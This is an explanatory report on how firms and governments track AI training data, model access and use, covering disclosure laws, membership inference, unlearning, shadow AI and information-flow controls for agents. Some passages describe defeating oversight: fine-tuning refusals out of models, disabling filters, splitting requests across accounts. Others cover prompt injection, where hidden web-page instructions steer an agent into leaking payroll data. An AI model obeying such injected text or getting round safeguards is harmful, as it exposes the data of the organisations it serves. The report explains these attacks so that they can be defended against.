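# Monitoring and control of AI data flows and model use by organisations and governments

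## What is there to monitor, and who could do it?

Monitoring and control of AI concerns how far anyone can track the data that goes into AI systems, who gets access to them, and what those people do with them. Companies want this information to protect their own data and catch customers who break their terms. Governments want it because privacy law, export rules and the newer safety rules for advanced AI all depend on somebody being able to detect breaches. Nobody has a complete view, because several firms are usually involved in supplying an AI product and each keeps records of its own part.

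They pass along a model, which is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. A computer has adjusted these weights by working through examples. Anyone who has the weights can run the model or change it.

### From data to action

A developer starts by copying text, images and code from the open web and getting more data from suppliers. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) names Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, as typical suppliers. The supplier knows what it handed over, and the developer knows what it took in if it kept good records. The people who wrote the text or took the photographs usually have no record that the supplier or the developer used their work.

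Next, the developer trains the model by running the data through large numbers of specialised chips, often for weeks. The developer's own logs of this are the most complete that anyone will have. If the chips belong to a cloud company, that company has records too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how cloud companies already record the type of hardware, chip-hours, power draw and network traffic for billing and fraud detection. The cloud company can tell from these records how much computing a customer did, but not which books the customer trained on.

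The finished weights are files kept on the developer's servers or in rented storage. The access log is the important record to monitor because it shows who opened or copied them, but outsiders normally cannot see it.

The developer then gives people access to the model, and how it does so determines most of what anyone can see later. If it offers its own app or API (an interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model), the developer, now the model's "provider", has the customer's account and receives each request. If a cloud company resells the model, that company receives the requests. If the developer publishes the weights for download, the site that hosts the file can count copies but can't see how they are used.

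Most customers at this stage are businesses. A deployer uses a model in its own work or products, while a downstream developer modifies a model or builds a product on it, often for deployers to buy. Both groups are large. Williams and colleagues counted more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face, the main public library of models, many of them apparently altered versions of earlier ones. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 client organisations to 18,000 during 2023. A regulator could visit the leading developers in a week, but it could never visit all of these businesses.

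The final stage is outputs and actions. A person acts on the model's answer, or an AI agent (a system that can send e-mail, spend money or run code) acts directly. The deployer is best placed to observe this, but only inside its own product. Once someone pastes the text into a letter, tracing it back to the model depends on whether anybody recorded where it came from.

The European Union's AI Act tries to make organisations pass information along this chain. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) traces the steps for a hiring tool. The model's provider publishes a summary and gives documentation to the company that builds the tool, which gives instructions for use to the personnel department. The department monitors the outputs, tells applicants that AI played a part, and must be able to explain a decision to any applicant who asks. Documents about the model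 move down the chain, but records of its actual use mostly stay where they were created. The duty to explain is difficult to meet because the department cannot examine the model. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) makes the same point about downstream developers, who have to base their explanations on those supplied by the firms above them, so the explanations become less reliable with each link.

The chain is also less orderly in practice than in theory. One firm may fill several places in it. OpenAI, for example, makes models and also runs a store for products built on them. Components call one another repeatedly and in loops. Neumann and Singh (2026) conclude in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each party generally sees the part it manages, and that typically no one can observe all the parts together.

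### Hosted and open-weight models

The weights of a hosted model stay on machines that the provider or a cloud company runs. Every request has to go to those machines, so the host can monitor use there. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists five points at which someone can monitor a running system: the hardware, the inputs, the model's internal computations, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and the outputs. Whoever runs the model can in principle monitor all five, while a customer who reaches it through an API can count on access to only the inputs and outputs.

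An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The person who runs it has access to all five points, and the developer has access to none. Bengio and colleagues say people can use and modify such models without the developer's oversight or control. Ansari goes further, saying that a model on someone's own computer has no shared system of monitoring at all. The developer also cannot recall an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues put these models less than a year behind the best closed ones by late 2025, which makes the lack of control matter more.

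When a cloud company hosts an open-weight model, logging is possible but not certain. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out many companies' models through a service named Bedrock. It keeps suspicious-looking traffic to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days, but OpenAI's open-weight models on the same service are exempt, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Open weights also don't make a finished product transparent. Neumann and Singh point out that an auditor may be able to inspect every number in the model and still know nothing about the filters, databases and instructions that a company has added to it.

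### Evidence, proof and action

People often use "monitoring" for three jobs that need different tools. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes monitoring, which produces evidence of what a system is doing; verification, which gives assurance that the evidence is true; and enforcement, which limits what the system does. For example, a cloud company's log of requests is monitoring, attestation (cryptographic evidence that a stated model ran on stated hardware) is verification, and suspending the customer's account is enforcement.

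Verification is the task that policymakers most easily overlook. The AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computing to train, but the developers themselves report how much they used. Ansari found in his hardware study that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to check such figures, so regulators have to take them on trust.

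Even undisputed evidence of misuse may not be enough to identify the offender or stop the misuse. Suppose the police find a collection of AI-generated child abuse images. To attribute it, they must connect the images to a model and then to a person. Identifying the model may not help much in finding the person, because the most common tools for this offence, according to Bengio and colleagues, are modified open-weight image generators, and any number of people may have copies. To stop the misuse, the police need control over something the offender cannot do without, such as an account or a computer. If the offender keeps a copy of the weights on a private disk, the police cannot use it to stop them until they know whose disk it is.

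Attribution can fail inside a single product too. Neumann and Singh imagine a workplace chatbot to which an employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A separate company's service classifies the case as a mental health crisis. The model writes a suitable reply, and the employer receives a formal report, though the employee may only have had a bad afternoon. Even if each component had a complete log and worked as its maker intended, the parties could still argue about whose mistake it was.

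However, restricting the use of a model does not always require reading what passes through it. For example, a cap on requests per hour slows down anyone who needs thousands of answers.

### A hospital's notes

In a hypothetical hospital, doctors paste patient notes into a chatbot that drafts discharge letters. A small software company makes the chatbot, which uses Claude Fable 5.2, a model owned by the AI company Anthropic and run on Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service. When a doctor presses "send", the notes go to the software company, which adds its own instructions and forwards everything to AWS, where the model writes the letter. The table shows who could answer some obvious questions about that letter.

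| | Hospital | Chatbot company | Cloud host (AWS) | Model developer (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the notes contain? | Yes | Yes | Its machines process them; it may store them for up to 30 days | No |
| Which doctor sent them? | Yes | Only if the hospital passes on the name | No, it knows the chatbot company's account | No |
| What instructions went with them? | Only if the chatbot company tells it | Yes | Same as for the notes | No |
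| What was the model trained on? | No | Only what the developer discloses | Only what the developer discloses | Yes, as far as its records go |
| What happened to the patient? | Yes | No | No | No |

The last column shows that an AI company does not necessarily see the data its model processes. AWS's *Data protection* explains that AWS copies each model into accounts that only AWS can enter, so the developer has no access to the logs, the prompts or the answers. If the chatbot company had bought access directly from Anthropic, Anthropic would be the host, and the third column would describe its position.

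How much AWS stores depends on the model and on a setting. For Claude Fable 5.2, according to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS refuses requests unless the customer has accepted storage for up to 30 days and possible review by AWS staff. For the older Claude Opus 4.8, it stores nothing, whatever the setting. If the chatbot company has already accepted storage and later replaces the older model with the newer one, AWS will start storing patients' notes for up to 30 days without the doctors seeing any change except better letters.

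The chatbot company is the customer here, and it chooses the setting. If AWS suspects abuse, it emails questions to the address on that company's account and may suspend the account if it gets no reply. The hospital might not hear about the matter until the chatbot stops working. The terms also change. According to the version of AWS's *Data retention* online in June 2026, certain models were available only to customers who let AWS share their data with the model's developer. By November, AWS was sharing no data with developers and had reclassified that option as legacy, so a hospital lawyer who had checked the terms in June would have needed to check them again.

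American health privacy law also covers the companies further down this chain. McDonald Hopkins' *OCR addresses business associate concerns for cloud services*, a law firm's summary of guidance from the US health department, describes agreements linking the hospital to its supplier and the supplier to its cloud company. The duties apply even to a cloud company that holds only encrypted records and has no key, as another law firm, ZwillGen (2016), also concluded from the guidance. These agreements give the hospital promises and someone to sue, but no evidence that the promises are kept. If the chatbot company quietly kept copies of the notes, nothing in the hospital's own systems would show it.

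The hospital could avoid most of this by running an open-weight model on its own servers, so that the notes never leave the building. But then only the hospital could notice if an employee misused the model. Keeping data private conflicts with detecting misuse wherever a host reads its customers' requests, and Ansari compares the legal problem more to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting.

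### Who might defeat oversight, and with what means

Everyone in the hospital story follows the rules, but Ansari also distinguishes four positions from which a person or organisation may defeat oversight: developer, deployer, user, and modifier of the model (he calls the last a "fine-tuner", someone who gives a model a short round of further training). A dishonest developer can misreport what it trained the model on or how the model did in safety tests, before anyone else has had access to it. A deployer can turn off filters or serve a different model from the one in the contract. A user can hide the purpose of a request or divide the work among several accounts. A modifier can retrain the model until it no longer refuses what its developer taught it to refuse.

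Controls that work against one of these actors may do nothing against another. Retraining can remove a model's refusals because that behaviour is stored in the weights. It does not affect a separate filter on the host's machines, or the host's power to close an account, unless the modifier also runs the host. Request logs can expose a careless user, but a deployer that runs the weights on its own computers will not appear in anyone else's logs.

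Williams and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident, and that a downstream developer who knows little about the original model may not notice. The original developer cannot foresee every change that thousands of customers will make.

What someone can do from each position depends on their resources, so Ansari combines the four positions with three levels of capability, the highest being a state. Someone with a laptop and a credit card mostly has to use services run by other people, who set the rules and keep the logs. A government can buy chips, build a data centre and run a model there, where the account checks, filters and suspensions of commercial platforms don't apply. Of the twenty mechanisms Ansari rated, thirteen were adequate against the weakest kind of user and none against a state acting as deployer. Money matters least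 to the modifier, because fine-tuning typically costs less than one per cent as much as the original training, by an estimate that Williams and colleagues cite. A small group that has the weights can therefore alter a model it could never have afforded to build.

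## Can anyone establish what data a model was trained on?

Outsiders who want to know what a model was trained on must either rely on what the developer and its suppliers choose to publish or test the model for signs of particular texts. Most of the published documents are vague, and the tests work far better for a large archive than for a single article.

### Records of datasets

In 2023 researchers at Stanford found more than a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a free dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. *AI Data Transparency* (Worth, Snaith and colleagues, 2024) cites the case because poor documentation made it hard to establish which other models had used the dataset.

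Forms for such documentation have existed for years. In a datasheet, the maker of a dataset records where the material came from and how they collected it, and a model card provides similar documentation for a model. Few developers fill them in thoroughly. Worth and colleagues looked for public information about the data behind 54 AI systems that had featured in reports of harm. They could not identify the underlying model for 29 of them. The other 25 met on average two of ten basic criteria, such as stating the size or sources of the data, and none had any public information about licences.

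Dataset licences are often missing or wrong. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced the origins of 1,858 text datasets commonly used for fine-tuning. More than 72% had no stated licence on the sites where people download them. The team searched each dataset's code repository, research paper and download page, ignored licences that covered only the code, and reduced the share without a licence to 30%. Of the licences it checked on Hugging Face, 66% were in the wrong category of permitted use, often one more permissive than the dataset's author had intended.

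Much of the missing information therefore existed somewhere, and developers can now search the results with a free tool. However, the audit relied on the licences that dataset makers reported, and someone who assembles a dataset from other people's web pages may have no right to license it. The audit also covered datasets rather than models, so a developer can use it to avoid a risky dataset, but a novelist can't use it to find out whether a company trained on her book.

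### Permission to copy from the web

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell each crawler (a program that copies web pages automatically) which pages it may fetch. The file does not block anything, so it works only if the crawler's operator chooses to obey it. Many owners have tightened their instructions since chatbots became popular. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined C4, a widely used collection of web text, and found that owners had closed off more than 28% of its most actively maintained sources within a year.

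Crawlers don't consistently follow robots.txt, the file where a website puts its instructions for them. In a 2025 experiment, Taein Kim and colleagues varied these instructions on their university's websites and observed 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. The bots followed strict instructions less often than mild ones, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. Logs from one university can't establish a compliance rate for the whole web, and crawlers that disguise themselves are harder to count.

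The file has legal weight in the European Union, where copyright law lets companies copy works for automated analysis unless the owner has reserved the right. In October 2026, the non-profit Creative Commons complained to the European Commission that there is no agreed standard for reserving this right and that crawlers ignore the existing tools. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) proposes an EU registry of opt-outs. This would give developers one place to check for them, but it would not cover copies that other people had already made.

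### What the law makes developers publish

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks, to publish a summary of their training content. This includes providers of open-weight models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for the summary and requires more detail for some kinds of data than for others.

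| Source of the data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Free public datasets | Names and links for the large ones, a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it used any, and of what type (text, images and so on) |
| Other private datasets | Names only if they are already public knowledge, otherwise a general description |
| Pages it crawled itself | Names and behaviour of its crawlers, dates, and the top 10% of web domains by amount of content |
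| Its users' data | Whether it used any, and from which of its services |
| Outputs of AI models | Names of models on the market, a description of any others |

The form also covers the total amount of data, but only in broad bands. For text, the middle band runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens (pieces of words), so one model in that band may have been trained on ten thousand times as much text as another.

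A small blog outside the top 10% will not appear in the list. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers answer questions from the owners of such sites. Its AI Office checks whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office does not check whether a particular work is in the training data, so a provider could comply fully and a photographer might still not learn whether her pictures were used.

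The duty to publish a summary of training content began in August 2025, a year before the AI Office could enforce it, and the big companies mostly waited. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, March 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had none. The August count is in the title of a post by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin: *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December, the lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had reached 80, with 46 models still lacking a summary.

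The threat of fines probably did more to get summaries published than to make them informative. By December, the lab had given no summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta more than a C+ for transparency. The French company Pleias and the Swiss project Apertus got A grades, so the form can be completed properly, though projects built on public data disclose fewer secrets by describing it. In August, the lab found that no provider had listed the websites it crawled. Most of those using Common Crawl did not say which version, so nobody could look up the pages. Some left out the names of their crawlers, which website owners need to block them. Outsiders can grade a summary for completeness, but they have little to check its accuracy against.

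The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The recipients included developers that had published no summary of their training data. A company that does not answer can expect a second request and then a fine. The AI Office was still investigating in early December. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

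California's AB 2013, which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires less. Developers must publish a "high-level" summary of their training data. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out that the law does not define "high-level". Davis+Gilbert, another law firm, notes that the law sets no specific penalty. According to Goodwin (2026), the law may extend well beyond large developers to companies that substantially modify someone else's model. OpenAI and Anthropic responded with general descriptions that do not name individual datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

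*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that an illustrator might learn from the summary required under California's law where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it, but that the law does not expressly require a list of works. xAI asked a federal court to stop California from enforcing the law against it, and the court refused. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge on 18 November 2026 but had not published a decision by 28 November.

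Neither law relieves a rights holder of having to prove that a developer used their work. The press publisher Like Company faced this problem when it sued Google over the Gemini chatbot, in the first case on generative AI and copyright to reach the EU's highest court. In November 2026, Szpunar (2026) concluded in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, which does not bind the court, that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He accepted that the chatbot had presumably looked them up and used them when answering questions. The EU's form would not have helped with that either, because providers need not report material that a model only looks up.

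### Testing a finished model

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that advocates of these laws often compared them to nutrition labels. A food inspector who doubts a label can have the food tested in a laboratory. The closest equivalent for a model is membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given text was in the training data.

One test of whether a text was in a model's training data relies on how language models learn. A model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training raises the probabilities of the words that actually follow in the training texts. An examiner runs the candidate text through the model and scores it by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. The examiner then scores texts that the developer certainly did not use and sets a threshold that only, say, 1% of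 them exceed. That 1% is the false-positive rate, and the true-positive rate is the share of real training texts that exceed the same threshold.

If a test has a true-positive rate of 2% and a false-positive rate of 1%, a positive result is twice as likely for a training text as for any other, so it doubles the odds that the text was used in training. A journalist who thought there was a one in ten chance that the developer had used her article would start with odds of 1 to 9. A positive result would raise them to 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%. A negative result would barely change them, because the test misses 98% of training texts.

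Tests on real language models have been about this weak. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Michael Duan and colleagues, 2024) tested models trained on a public dataset, so the answers could be checked. In most settings the tests barely beat guessing. Each text is a tiny part of the data and is usually used in training only a few times, so it leaves little trace. Many texts outside the training data also share passages with texts inside it. In 2025 Jamie Hayes and colleagues tried a stronger method, which compares the model with many others trained on different samples of the data. In practical settings, a training text scored higher than an outside text less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could not afford to train such comparison models for a large commercial system.

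The same weak test is much more informative for a publisher with 10,000 articles. If the developer used none of them, about 100 should exceed the threshold, give or take 10 or so. If it used all of them, about 200 should. Chance would almost never produce 200, provided that the articles' scores are largely independent. The publisher still would not know which articles scored high because of training, but that may not matter in a lawsuit over the whole archive.

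Pratyush Maini and colleagues developed this idea in *LLM Dataset Inference* in 2024. They combined several kinds of score and compared the suspect texts with similar texts that the developer could not have had, such as an author's unpublished drafts. They distinguished the training portions of a public dataset from the held-out portions with no false positives.

The weakness is in the comparison texts. If the publisher's articles are so formulaic that 2% of them would exceed the threshold in any model, a developer that never used them would also produce 200 positives. To rule this out, the publisher needs articles that are just like the disputed ones except that the developer never used them. Newer articles won't do, because their new names and events make them less predictable. Duan and colleagues traced some earlier successes to this kind of difference in dates. Debeshee Das and colleagues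 showed in 2024 that simple methods that never used the model could beat published tests on the usual benchmarks by spotting differences between the two sets of texts.

Jie Zhang and colleagues drew the strongest conclusion in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, also from 2024. They argue that finding the true false-positive rate would require retraining the model without the disputed data, which nobody outside the developer can do. That seems right for texts that are already online. Drafts partly solve this problem, but they can differ from edited articles in ways that affect the score.

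### Planting evidence in advance

A publisher that plans ahead can create a valid comparison set. It writes a number of similar, meaningless strings, picks one at random as the canary and hides it in a web page. It keeps the others, the decoys, secret. When a new model comes out, the publisher uses it to score the canary and all the decoys.

If the canary never entered the training data, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, because the choice between it and the decoys was random. With *r* decoys, its chance of coming first by luck is 1/(*r* + 1), or one in a thousand with 999 decoys. This probability is the p-value. Calculating it doesn't require an estimate of how a model that wasn't trained on the canary would behave.

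Canaries have practical problems, however. A developer's filters may remove strange strings, and a string that appears only once may leave no measurable trace. The publisher also needs the model's probabilities, which a provider may not reveal. A positive result shows that the string reached the training data, but it may have come from a copy on another site. A canary also can't help anyone whose work a crawler collected before they planted it.

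Models sometimes reproduce a long, distinctive passage word for word, which is evidence that the passage was in their training data. If that data is open, anyone can search it for the source, but outsiders cannot do this for closed models. OLMoTrace, a tool that Jiacheng Liu and colleagues presented in 2025, searches trillions of words of training text in seconds and shows documents that match parts of an answer exactly. A match does not prove that the document caused the answer, since a common phrase may appear in thousands of places. The tool also misses ideas that the model has put into different words.

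A developer could prove more directly what data it had used. It could keep the data in the order it was used for training, save copies of the weights from different stages, and let an auditor repeat parts of the training to see whether the results agreed. This needs the developer's full cooperation and a lot of computing power.

### Why data is hard to govern

Even with better evidence, governments would have little control over data. One company's use of a dataset doesn't deplete it for others, and perfect copies are nearly free. It is also hard to stop people from using material that is already online. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) contrasts data, which can be carried on a hard drive, with computing power, which needs large buildings full of specialised hardware.

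Developers also increasingly make their own data with AI models, sometimes by distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Hausenloy and colleagues concede that this could undermine their whole approach, because controls on suppliers don't cover data that a developer generates privately.

They nevertheless propose controls at each stage. Writers and website owners could put registered markers in dangerous material, and developers would have to search their data for the markers and leave that material out. Unlike the secret canaries above, these markers help honest developers avoid the material, but a dishonest developer that knows what to look for can delete the marker and keep the text. Companies that collect web pages would have to record the source of each one. Data vendors would verify the identity of customers who buy large or sensitive datasets, much as banks do. This would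 make secret purchases harder, but it would not affect free data.

The most useful proposal is probably that large developers disclose their datasets to a government auditor. Trade secrets are a reason to keep public summaries vague, but a much weaker reason to withhold details from an auditor. The auditor would still need a way to detect datasets the developer had left out, such as repeating parts of the training. Developers would also have to filter out harmful material, which raises the problem of who decides what is harmful, since a model may need to have seen racist text to recognise it. Most of these measures are still proposals, so there is little evidence of how well they would work on AI companies.

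### Taking data back out

A developer can easily leave a text out of its next model, but removing the text's influence from an existing model is much harder. The surest way is to delete the model, which the US Federal Trade Commission has made companies do. A 2021 settlement required the photo app company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022, WW (formerly Weight Watchers) agreed to destroy data it had collected from young children without their parents' permission and any algorithms derived from that data.

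Those companies controlled the models they had to delete. A regulator would find it harder to order a model destroyed over a few disputed texts among billions if the model was very expensive to train and has millions of users. If the developer had already published the weights, an order against the developer would not apply to anyone else's copy.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make a model "unlearn" particular data. Retraining the model without the data works, but usually costs too much. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper method in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). The developer divides the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To remove a text, the developer retrains only the model that used it, this time without the text. But the developer has to plan for this from the start, and many small models may perform worse than one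 large one.

Methods that need less computation give the finished model a little extra training to make it less likely to produce the unwanted text. They often hide the knowledge without removing it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, a 2024 paper by Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues, tested the effect of storing such models' weights less precisely, a routine way to save memory. With methods designed to preserve general abilities, the models retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge on average before their weights were rounded, and 83% afterwards.

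A regulator would also struggle to check whether a company had obeyed an order to make a model unlearn a text. The text's score on membership tests might fall, but this could also happen if the company had only suppressed the text without removing what the model had learned from it.

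## Can an organisation follow its own data once it uses AI?

Because data is so hard to remove from a model, organisations have good reason to track where their data goes before it reaches one. Most can track it only through AI tools they chose and set up themselves, and a lot of AI use at work happens in other tools.

### How data gets out of sight

In 2023, a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to help write a court report about the risks to a young child, and typed in personal details of the case. The report cited a doll, which the child's father had used for sexual purposes, as a sign that the parents provided "age-appropriate toys". Victoria's information commissioner reported in 2024 that nearly 900 staff in the worker's department, about 13%, had visited the ChatGPT website in the second half of 2023. Records of visits don't show what anyone typed,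 so when the department reviewed a year of cases from the worker's unit, it had to look for signs of ChatGPT in the writing. It found them in 100 cases.

Security specialists call unapproved use of AI at work "shadow AI". The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,000 people worldwide for a 2025 study. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that 58% of employees regularly used AI at work, more often through free public tools (70%) than through tools from their employer (42%). Some 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. ClickOnDetroit's *Shadow AI* (2026) reports that 48% had uploaded sensitive company or customer information, a figure that seems to come from the same survey. People who hide their AI use from a manager may also hide it from a survey, so the true figures could be higher.

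Most measurements of employees' AI use come from companies that sell monitoring software. One of them, Harmonic Security, found that 64.5% of activity on personal and free AI accounts was work-related, according to Tech Edition's *Companies struggle to track employees’ use of AI tools at work*. These companies can measure only the computers that run their software, and they profit from alarming results. But surveys also find that workers use personal accounts for their jobs. In one survey reported by the television station KRDO, 36.8% of workers used AI for their jobs at least partly through a personal account.

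Managers often know that their employees use unapproved tools. In a survey described in Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*, 57% of the employees who had shared possibly sensitive information with such tools said their direct manager knew of and supported their use. The people responsible for the organisation's data may still not know about it.

Data can also leave through software the organisation approved years ago. When the supplier of a payroll system adds a "summarise" button, the text may go from the supplier's servers to a model on a third company's machines without crossing the customer's network. Add-on apps are another route. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 8,000 outside apps for Microsoft's office software, not all of them AI products. The permissions such apps request can give them access to an organisation's emails, files,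 calendars and chats.

An organisation's chatbot can show data to the wrong employee. Company chatbots commonly use retrieval, where software searches internal files for relevant passages and adds them to the question before the model answers. If the search runs from an account that can open everything, a junior employee who asks about pay may get a passage from a file she isn't allowed to open. Sometimes the file permissions were already wrong, but nobody noticed until a chatbot made the files easy to find. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) cites a 2024 report that Microsoft's Copilot assistant had let staff read personnel documents and chief executives' emails. The paper argues that such a system should use a document only if everyone in the conversation is allowed to read it.

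An agent connected to mail, files and the web can send an organisation's data out without anyone pasting it anywhere. It may do so by mistake, or because an outsider has hidden instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads, an attack called prompt injection. The attack works because a language model receives the user's request and the text of the page or email as one stream of words, and cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from the outsider's.

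### Inventories, gateways and contracts

Organisations usually start with an inventory of the AI tools in use. They can compile one from purchase records, sign-in logs, lists of installed programs and records of the websites staff visit. *Detecting Shadow AI* presents an open detector for unapproved agents on work computers. An inventory will miss a chatbot on an employee's own phone, and it goes out of date whenever a supplier switches on a new feature.

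An organisation can buy approved accounts so that it knows who is using the tool and on what terms. It may also be able to see the prompts, but often has to opt in. *Zero Data Retention in LLM-based Enterprise AI Assistants* (2025), for example, describes Microsoft's audit controls for Copilot as opt-in. The approved tool also has to meet employees' needs. In the Journal of Accountancy survey, 52% said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said these fully met their needs.

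Approved AI tools can also leak data. The security company BlackFog surveyed 400 security managers at large British and American companies, and 47% had seen AI tools expose sensitive data. Of those with an incident, 77% said it involved an approved tool (Mitchell, 2026, *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data*). Companies are much more likely to notice an incident in a tool they monitor, so this doesn't mean that approved tools are more dangerous.

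An organisation can monitor what staff send to AI services by routing requests through a gateway, a server that records the user, the prompt and the answer, and can refuse a request. Web traffic is encrypted, so ordinary network equipment shows which site an employee visits but not the text they send. A gateway can decrypt the text if the organisation installs its own security certificate on work computers. The gateway then encrypts each request again before sending it on. This method doesn't cover a personal phone on a mobile connection or a "summarise" button in a payroll supplier's software, because neither sends its AI requests through the gateway.

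A monitoring log is itself a large store of sensitive text. Uber, for example, records what AI agents do on its staff's MacBooks. *ADR* (2026), which describes the system, says Uber keeps the records for 13 months, removes passwords and similar secrets where it can, and lets only security staff read the rest.

Data-loss prevention software checks outgoing text for confidential content. It can look for patterns such as bank account numbers, words such as "confidential", or passages that match a protected document. These checks work well on copied text but badly on paraphrase. If an employee writes that the finance director earns about twice as much as the head of sales, the sentence contains no salary figure and matches nothing in the payroll file. A photograph of the screen may also get past a filter that reads only text.

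False alarms limit how strict the filter can be. Suppose staff send 10,000 prompts a day, 100 of which contain confidential data. If the filter catches 80 of these but also flags 2% of the harmless prompts, it will raise 278 alerts a day, and 198 of them will be false. Security staff may then loosen the filter or stop reading the alerts carefully.

Once data has reached a supplier, the organisation depends mainly on its contract. The contract can forbid training on the data, limit how long the supplier keeps it (terms differ widely between services), restrict the countries it may go to and give the organisation a right to an audit. As in the hospital example, the organisation can rarely check these promises for itself. The contract also doesn't cover employees' personal accounts, because the employees accepted those terms themselves.

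### Labelling data for agents

Information-flow control checks what data went into a message, whereas a content filter checks the message's words. Computer scientists have studied this method since the 1970s. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) applied it to AI agents in FIDES, a system they built at Microsoft and describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*.

In FIDES, each piece of data has two labels. The confidentiality label lists who may read it. The trust label records whether the data comes from a trusted source or one that an attacker could have tampered with.

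Anything the agent makes from the data inherits the data's labels. If *R<sub>x</sub>* and *R<sub>y</sub>* are the lists of people who may read *x* and *y*, then only people on both lists, *R<sub>x</sub>* ∩ *R<sub>y</sub>*, may read a text derived from *x* and *y*. The new text counts as trusted only if both sources are trusted. Since it is hard to tell which words in a prompt influenced a model's answer, FIDES assumes that all of them did.

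Before the agent does anything with outside effects, ordinary software (not the model) checks the labels against two rules:

- **Trust rule:** only trusted data may have influenced the decision to act.
- **Reader rule:** everyone who will receive the data must be on its list of readers.

Suppose Ana, a head of personnel, asks an agent to compare the company's salaries with those on a recruitment website and email a summary to an outside consultant. The payroll file is trusted, and only Ana and Ben, the finance director, may read it. Anyone may read the web page, but it is untrusted. The summary inherits the shorter list of readers, Ana and Ben, and the lower level of trust.

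The email to the consultant breaks both rules, so the software blocks it or asks Ana to approve it. The software would do the same if the model had reworded everything and left out every figure, or if the agent were following hidden instructions on the web page to send the payroll to a stranger.

An organisation must also decide whether an email has to satisfy both rules or only one. The table shows the difference, assuming the agent reads all its sources directly.

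| What the agent has read | Recipient | Trust rule | Reader rule | Result if one rule is enough | Result if both are required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll file | Ben | Met | Met | Sent | Sent |
| Payroll file | Consultant | Met | Broken | Sent | Blocked |
| Payroll file and web page | Ben | Broken | Met | Sent | Blocked |
| Payroll file and web page | Consultant | Broken | Broken | Blocked | Blocked |

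The policy in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lets a tool send data out if either rule is met. Under this policy, the payroll in the second row goes to the consultant because Ana asked for it and no outsider could have influenced the decision. This protects the company from attackers but not from Ana. A company worried about its own staff would need to require both rules, which would block more legitimate work.

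Labels also tend to become stricter as the agent works. Once it has read one untrusted page, all its later decisions count as untrusted. To avoid this, FIDES uses two models, an idea that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A planning model chooses the actions but sees only placeholders for untrusted data. A second, "quarantined" model reads the data but can't take actions. In Ana's case, the planner could choose to email Ben, have the quarantined model write the comparison, and insert it into the email without reading it. The web page could still make the comparison misleading, but it couldn't change where the email went.

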